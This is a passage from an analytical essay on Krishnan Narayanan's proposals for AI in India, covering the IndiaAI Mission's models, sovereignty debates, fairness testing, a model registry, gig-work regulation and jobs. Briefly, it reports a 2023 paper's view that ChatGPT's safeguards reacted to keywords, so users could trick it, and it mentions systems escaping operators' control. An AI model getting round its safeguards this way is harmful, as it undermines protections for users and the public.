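Narayanan and Venkat Ramaswamy present a broader version of the idea in a newsletter post about Saudi Arabia's AI plans. They describe traditional DPI as "static, transaction-oriented platforms" and propose "Co-DPI", which would keep learning from the people who use it. They trace the concept to their book *The Co-Intelligence Revolution* (2025). In a later post that he signed alone, *COIN #185. Toward Co-DPIs for Co-Innovating Social Change*, Ramaswamy (2026) says the next generation of these systems should "help society learn better together with AI systems".

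For example, teachers in one district might record what worked in their classrooms, AI would translate and summarise their notes, and teachers elsewhere would try the methods and report back. That would be useful, and UPI can't do it. But the proposal is much less specific than the list in Shaastra. Its basic unit, the TDI, is called a "token of digital intelligence" in Scroll.in's extract from the book, a "Tokenized Digital Intelligence" in the joint post and a "Tokenized Dynamic Intelligence" in Ramaswamy's post. The extract defines TDIs as "modular units of actionable intelligence", but an engineer could build very little from that definition.

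Prabir Purkayastha, a writer and activist, had the same difficulty with the book. In his review, *Unlocking New Frontiers of Value* (2026), he complains of a "torrent of words" that the book never properly explains, which seems a fair criticism. He also says it discusses Nvidia's CUDA software, which opened up GPUs to general computing, almost entirely as a business success and hardly explains what the software did.

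He also accuses them of hyping language models, which he thinks mimic text without understanding it. This is a strange charge against Narayanan, who had written with Ravindran in Shaastra that even the latest models were limited by their training data and "struggle with truly novel questions".

Both Purkayastha's view and that passage now look badly out of date, because AI models have since helped to answer novel questions in mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about distances between points in a plane, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, 2026). By July, Anthropic's Fable model had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao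 thought it highly unlikely that brute force had found it.

Ravindran and Narayanan also warned that models can do unpredictably badly on data unlike their training data. The results in mathematics don't refute that, because a model that can prove a theorem can still misunderstand a farmer in Anantapur. But the results weaken the case for settling permanently for small models, because a country without access to the best models now loses a research tool as well as a better chatbot.

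### Two rival plans

Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys who led the creation of Aadhaar, doesn't want India to spend its money on large language models. "Let the big boys in the (Silicon) Valley do it", he said, in remarks quoted by Dinesh Narayanan. He wants India to use their models to create synthetic data, train small models quickly and become the "use case capital" of AI.

Dinesh Narayanan defends this with India's record. An Indian operating system failed, and attempts to make semiconductors since 1976 have had little success. But selling software services created an industry with 5.4 million employees and $205 billion in exports in 2024. In *India Must Build on Existing AI Systems* (2025), the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa adds that the world already has dozens of foundation models, many of them free. Sushant Sachdeva, a researcher at OpenAI, gave similar advice in Storyboard18's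 *India should prioritise Indic AI models over foundational ones, says OpenAI researcher* (2026), though following it would mean India not competing with his employer.

*Why India Must Build Its Own Language Models*, in Outlook Business, argues in reply that good models now depend more on innovation than on endless resources. DeepSeek lends some support to that argument, but it also supports Nilekani's position because it gave India a free model to adapt. Nilekani and Krishnan Narayanan are closer than the debate suggests. Both would start with small models, and they differ mainly on whether India should then train large ones itself.

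In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos and Fable models, as Shaastra reported. The order was the best evidence yet for those who want India to build its own models. The brokerage Bernstein responded that reliance on foreign models could leave Indian firms "one or two generations" behind, according to Prokerala's *India must build foundational AI models to avoid foreign dependence* (2026). In November Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, warned that India could become a "digital colony", in Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). Raghavan has a commercial interest because Sarvam sells an alternative to foreign models, but the June order made the risk hard to dismiss.

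Narayanan's colleague Dayasindhu and Rishikesha Krishnan had wanted a bolder plan well before the American order. In *We need to Replicate Aadhaar Experience in Foundational AI*, they welcomed the Mission's focus on Indian problems but would have liked the option of a national team building a general-purpose model to international standards, as a base for smaller models and applications. They thought a national mission could attract the best Indian professionals at home and abroad, as Aadhaar and UPI had. Under their proposal, the government would also give customers incentives to use the result.

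This plan has an advantage over the Mission's approach of supporting many developers, because a single team could get enough GPUs for a large model and would learn skills that fine-tuning doesn't teach. But Aadhaar is a weak precedent. It had no foreign competitors releasing better products every few months, whereas the national team would have to keep producing new models just to keep up, and subsidised customers might be stuck with a worse product. Krishnan and Dayasindhu hoped to find "the Nandan Nilekani" of AI for the job, but Nilekani himself thinks India shouldn't do it. They later praised Indian companies for applying AI to immediate local problems, according to IIMB.

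ISAS, a research institute in Singapore, favours a "layered, middle path" between strategic autonomy and pragmatic adaptation (ISAS, 2026). Krishnan Narayanan and the Mission take much the same position.

### What the Mission's money bought

The Mission had received 506 proposals by the end of April 2025 and eventually chose 20, starting with Sarvam, which planned a 120-billion-parameter model. *All About India's Indigenous AI LLM Models* (Madgula, 2026) reports that Sarvam, Gnani and BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay, unveiled models in February 2026, around the time of the AI summit. The models came a few months later than Vaishnaw had promised. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) lists Sarvam models of 30 and 105 billion parameters, a speech-to-speech model from Gnani and multilingual models from BharatGen.

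Public support has been very uneven. BharatGen received ₹988 crore ($112 million), according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India's Big AI Build*. That is almost a tenth of the Mission's budget. The smallest award was ₹2.61 crore, by IMPRI's count. Sarvam got subsidised access to about 4,000 GPUs, twice as many as DeepSeek reported using.

More models followed in November. Soket's EKA-1 is meant for mathematics, coding and reasoning, and its chief executive says the company tailored it to Indian banking, financial services and cybersecurity. On 26 November MeitY launched Chariot-1, a language model and a speech generator that their developer trained from scratch in India, according to Prokerala's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Versions of the language model range from 745 million to 10.7 billion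 parameters, as Faisal (2026) reported in *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages*.

Nearly all the models whose sizes are known here are small by Shaastra's definition, and Narayanan and Ravindran wanted India to start with small models. Their quality is harder to judge. IANS's report on the announcement of EKA-1 and Dhīr gave no scores against foreign models. S. Krishnan of MeitY told Choudhury and Tripathi, in *MeitY Secretary S Krishnan*, that an Indian foundation model must compete globally to succeed. By contrast, Nanubala Gnana Sai, an AI safety fellow in Cambridge, told AFP that Indian models might not rival ChatGPT on benchmarks but would give the Global South leverage, according to The Standard's *India chases DeepSeek moment with homegrown AI models*.

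The foreign models available to Indian developers have become very good. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the best closed models with models whose weights (their parameters) anyone can download. For each open model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

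Other measures show a larger gap for open models. Epoch AI, a research group, found that they have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Even ten months is a short delay for most Indian businesses and hospitals.

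This evidence supports Nilekani's position in the short term. It also counters part of Bernstein's warning, because no government can take back weights that Indian developers have already downloaded. But a government can stop the next release, and India would then be relying on the goodwill of Chinese companies and their government.

Open models also cost money to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). That is nearly 29 times as many as Sarvam's largest model. At one byte per parameter, just holding Kimi K3.1 Pro in memory would take 38 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, while the largest Chariot-1 model would fit on one.

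## Safety, regulation and the effect on workers

A hospital that uses an AI model, Indian or foreign, still has to check whether it is safe for patients. Narayanan and Ravindran wrote a 2024 Times of India article that CeRAI lists as "AI safety isn't just about preventing a 'rogue AI'". The title implies that safety includes preventing other harms as well as loss of control. Their 2025 Shaastra article gives a clearer idea of which harms concern them in India.

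### Fairness in Indian conditions

In Shaastra, Ravindran and Narayanan write that language models should follow responsible-AI principles and offer "assurances of some notion of safety". They write that India has its own ideas of fairness and its own stereotypes, and that AI systems have to handle regional dialects and accents as well as languages. They want researchers to test models for fairness and prejudiced language.

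Dialects need separate tests because the average error rate can look tolerable even when the software works badly for some dialects. Suppose nine in ten speakers in a test of Telugu speech recognition use the dialect that the developers know best. The software gets 5% of their words wrong and 40% of everyone else's. The overall error rate is then 8.5%, although a tenth of the speakers can hardly use the product.

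Stereotypes are harder to test for, and the authors don't name any or say what would count as fair treatment. Caste is an obvious example. If a bank deleted caste from its data, its model might still discriminate, because surnames and addresses often reveal caste. To check, the bank would have to compare how the model treats equally creditworthy applicants from different castes, which would require the caste data it had deleted.

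The two men also list factual accuracy among their concerns, and Narayanan had raised it before. In *Understanding Generative AI*, Gopalakrishnan, Narayanan and Dayasindhu (2023) warned that ChatGPT invents facts and presents them convincingly. They also thought its safeguards reacted to words like "violence" rather than the concept itself, so users could easily trick it. The paper includes a longer list of risks, including discrimination in credit scoring, but ChatGPT wrote that list in answer to a question they asked, so it can't be taken as Narayanan's opinion.

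### What a model registry would need

Ravindran and Narayanan propose an "AI Model Registry to track and govern AI deployment across key sectors". They describe it in half a sentence and don't say who would have to register, what registrants would disclose or who would act on the information.

One model can answer questions about appointments in one hospital and suggest diagnoses in another. A registry that listed only models would therefore leave out the most important information, which is how they are used. Developers could register each model once, and hospitals, banks and government departments could register the uses that seriously affect people. Each entry would need to give the model's version and purpose, its test results by language and dialect, and the person responsible for correcting mistakes. A hospital's fine-tuned version may behave differently from the one the developer registered,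 so the rules would have to specify which changes require a new entry.

Someone also has to read the entries and be able to act on them. Existing regulators are the natural choice. The Reserve Bank of India, for example, already supervises banks and could tell one to stop using a faulty model. Registration would probably have to be compulsory, at least for high-stakes uses, because companies with problems to hide would be the least likely to volunteer.

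### Between binding rules and self-governance

Narayanan has written about regulation mostly in connection with particular problems, so his general position has to be inferred. Gopalakrishnan, Narayanan and Dayasindhu (2023) distinguished between simple and sensitive uses of conversational AI in another paper from March 2023, *How to ensure the fair use of the data that powers conversational AI tools*. They thought chatbots in healthcare, education and finance might need "rigorous sandbox testing and policy guardrails", but saw fewer problems with a company chatbot that helps employees book rooms and claim expenses.

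Gopalakrishnan and colleagues gave the example of a start-up that answers questions about products by drawing on customer reviews from shopping sites. They wrote that the sites may need customers' explicit permission to anonymise and share the reviews, and that customers should be able to opt out. The two rules treat customers who don't respond differently, since their reviews can be shared under an opt-out but not if explicit permission is required. For a start-up that needs millions of reviews, this could decide whether the service is possible. They also expected the government to set standards for anonymisation and penalties for wilful breaches.

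Narayanan's later work with Omir Kumar, a policy analyst at CeRAI, at first leaned towards flexibility. In *AI and the Future of Work in India* (2025), they wanted AI policy at this early stage to encourage open models and the exchange of technical knowledge. They also wanted India's AI Safety Institute to become a "stewarding institution", the government's term for a body that balances public welfare and innovation. Safety institutes test models and draw up guidelines. Kumar and Narayanan noted that Japan and the United States favour flexible procedures while the EU sets more formal standards that feed into regulation, but they didn't say which approach India should follow.

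*The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (Kumar and Narayanan, 2026) is more definite about gig work. It describes a choice between light-touch and heavy regulation and recommends a "pragmatic middle path", in which platforms would form an industry association and draw up a code of conduct with workers' representatives, under government oversight. It also recommends a law requiring platforms to explain any high-stakes automated decision, such as closing a worker's account or sharply reducing earnings, and to let the worker appeal to a human. Karnataka already has a law that does part of this by requiring platforms to tell workers, in plain language, how to get information about the automated systems that affect them.

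Narayanan supports binding rules where software can take away someone's livelihood, and would leave much of the rest to a supervised industry code. He hasn't said whether he would apply the same approach to the companies that build foundation models.

The government's November 2025 guidelines rely more on voluntary action. One of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint". They recommend that companies publish transparency reports and set up complaint channels, and that India create a national database of AI incidents. The researcher Amber Sinha has criticised them for relying largely on industry self-regulation. Their defenders can reply that Indian law already covers fraud, consumer protection and personal data, and that detailed AI rules would soon be out of date. But self-regulation works badly when a company profits from the practice it is supposed to correct, and a delivery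 platform may well profit from a pay formula that its couriers can't understand.

Sinha's criticism would also apply to Kumar and Narayanan's code of conduct, though not to the law they propose. Narayanan's own list of publications includes no response to the guidelines.

### Working for an app

CeRAI launched the gig-work report in 2025 at its Conclave on AI Governance. Kumar and Narayanan had interviewed 16 drivers, couriers and home-service workers in Bengaluru and the Delhi region, mostly in person. They also interviewed 21 other people by video, including the chief executive of the online grocer BigBasket, the head of data science at its rival Zepto and two representatives of a gig workers' union. Kumar had worked at the food-delivery company Zomato, according to The Tribune's *CeRAI calls for human-centric AI in gig work*.

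NITI Aayog counted about 7.7 million gig workers in India in 2020–21. Accounts from sixteen of them can show what kinds of problems occur, but not how often. The workers also described benefits. An electrician who had handed out visiting cards without finding customers could now support his family and pay off his debts through a platform.

Most of the workers didn't know what AI was, and they believed that team leaders, store managers or "a team in Bangalore" made the decisions about their orders and pay. On a podcast that The Tribune reported on, Narayanan said that workers "might say they've never used AI" although they feel its effects daily. But the workers were partly right, because even if software may have calculated their pay, people at the company could change it when they had to. While the authors were in Delhi, couriers at a company that delivers groceries within minutes went on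 strike because it had cut their pay while new recruits earned more for the same work. The company raised payouts and the strike ended.

The software also made simple mistakes. Platforms ask workers for selfies to check that they are wearing the uniform and haven't lent their account to someone else. One man sent a selfie in the company T-shirt and got a penalty for not wearing it. Another said a friend sometimes used his account without the system detecting it. Workers with such problems often had to argue with a chatbot. They most wanted to phone a person and get an answer by a fixed deadline.

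The worst stories came from the other interviewees, usually at second hand. One described a courier who lost ₹3,200 after a single customer complaint. Another described a warehouse where the system kept enforcing its targets during a flood. Workers also suspect that apps send them fewer orders as they get close to earning a bonus. Kumar and Narayanan say this "directly contravenes" the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, under which inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off. That judgement is reasonable if platforms do this deliberately, but orders might also slow down because demand falls after lunch. The companies' records could settle the matter, and Kumar and Narayanan sensibly recommend that platforms work with academic laboratories to assess how their algorithms affect workers.

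### Appeals, pay and a record of work

The most useful recommendations are about small details of the apps. A worker whose account is suspended would see the relevant rule, the evidence and a button to appeal on one screen. A driver would get at least 30 to 60 seconds to consider an offer, instead of five or ten, and would see the full calculation of the pay. Ratings would take account of heavy rain and slow restaurants. A company could make most of these changes without altering its business model.

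The recommendations would do less about low pay. The strikers in Delhi already knew the company had cut their pay, and an explanation wouldn't have restored it. Kumar and Narayanan recommend minimum earnings only "where feasible" and leave wage-setting algorithms to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new methods under supervision. They also don't require the human reviewer to be independent of the platform.

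The CeRAI proposals would spare a courier the penalty for getting stuck in traffic, but they also wouldn't stop a company from promising groceries in ten minutes. The British Safety Council's *India's 10-minute delivery model* reports that delivery workers across the country went on strike against ten-minute deliveries on New Year's Eve 2025, blaming them for accidents, stress and unstable incomes. Kumar and Narayanan wrote about the pressures of the job again in "Easing gig workers' stress", published in The Hindu Businessline in 2026.

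Their most ambitious idea is a Unified Workers Interface (UWI), which would apply the DPI approach to work. Every worker would have a digital identity that any platform could read. Employers would advertise tasks in a standard format, and the system would add the earnings and customer feedback from each finished job to the worker's record. It could also automatically deduct a social security contribution from every payment, even if the worker used four apps in a day. Workers could show their record to a bank when applying for a loan.

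This would let workers keep their good ratings when they leave a platform, which they can't do today. But bad ratings would also follow them, whereas a worker with a bad rating on one app can now start again on another. The authors themselves warn that customers punish couriers for things outside their control, and a permanent national record would make those unfair ratings much more harmful.

The authors also claim that UWI would make it irrelevant in practice whether the law treats gig workers as employees or as "partners" of the platform. This is true of little more than benefits and credit, because a digital record of earnings doesn't entitle a worker to a minimum wage. India's new labour codes extend social security to gig workers but leave occupational safety, wage security and collective rights largely unaddressed, according to Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Between recognition and protection*.

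Kumar and Narayanan suggest that the IndiaAI Mission could help start a programme of "data gigs", in which drivers and couriers earn extra money by labelling images, recording speech and checking the output of AI models. Uber has tried something similar with its drivers in India. Under their proposal, public bodies would order data on health, farming or local languages, and could make contractors disclose what they pay. This would help reduce India's shortage of data and raise workers' incomes. The simplest tasks may not last long, however, since Narayanan and Ravindran also want India to build tools that label data automatically.

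### Jobs

Most of the academics itihaasa interviewed in 2018 expected no large job losses. They were experts in AI rather than labour markets, and the tools they knew were much weaker than today's. Most of the gig workers also doubted that machines could replace them, because they thought robots couldn't handle potholes or stairs. A manager at a small quick-commerce warehouse preferred people because he could push them to work faster.

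In March 2023 Gopalakrishnan and colleagues predicted that coding tools would make software developers more productive "but not replace them entirely". They cited a claim by GitHub, which sells one of these tools, that it helped developers work up to 55% faster. The prediction about replacement is very safe, because it would hold even if an IT company dismissed half its programmers.

By 2025 Narayanan was more worried. In their article on the future of work, Kumar and Narayanan cited an IIM Ahmedabad survey in which 68% of white-collar employees expected AI to automate their jobs partly or fully within five years, and an International Labour Organization estimate that 75 million jobs worldwide are at risk. Those 75 million jobs are only 2.3% of employment, according to the gig-work report, and neither figure is a forecast of unemployment in India.

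The two men want the government to steer companies towards AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. They suggest subsidies and tax exemptions for products such as chatbots that advise farmers. They borrow the argument from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who think that investment can keep going to automation because it is ahead, even when the alternative would be more productive. This policy is difficult to apply because the same product can help workers or replace them. A coding tool that makes programmers faster lets a company take on more work or employ fewer people, and a tax official can't know in advance which the company will choose.

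Their proposals on training are more practical. They favour vocational courses, learning on the job and certificates that employers recognise, and warn against relying on university degrees alone. They say much less about people who lose their jobs anyway. The article mentions the "insuring" institutions that the government's Economic Survey had called for to support displaced workers, but does not propose any.

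### Severe risks and global governance

Most of the harms in Narayanan's work are local, like a misunderstood accent or an unfair suspension. India has few AI safety researchers, and working on these problems leaves them less time to study advanced systems that might escape their operators' control or help people build weapons. Narayanan could answer that the local harms already affect millions of people and that foreign laboratories have little reason to study them. His proposal for the AI Safety Institute also allows for both kinds of research, since he and Kumar include testing and the foundations of AI safety in such institutes' work. But they don't say how much of the institute's effort should go to severe risks.

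Critics made a similar complaint about the Delhi summit in February 2026. In the Carnegie India podcast *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, Singh and Ravindran (2026) discussed the complaint that India had "left frontier risks behind". Carnegie India said the conversation "sets the record straight". Ravindran was not a neutral judge, because he had co-chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI. He has since joined the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Any defence he makes of the summit is his own, not Narayanan's.

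A model registry would do little about severe risks from foreign systems. It would list the AI used in Indian hospitals and banks, but not a system that a foreign company ran for another purpose, even if that system broke into an Indian database. India would need foreign developers to report such incidents quickly, which would require international agreement.

Narayanan has published little on agreements of that kind. The 2018 itihaasa report compared countries' national AI strategies, mainly to see what India could learn from them. He is also one of five researchers on UPRIGHT, the CeRAI project that compares risky uses of generative AI in richer and poorer countries. UPRIGHT is a "seeding project", and none of his listed publications reports results from it. He takes no position in any of this work on an AI treaty or on international limits for the most advanced models.
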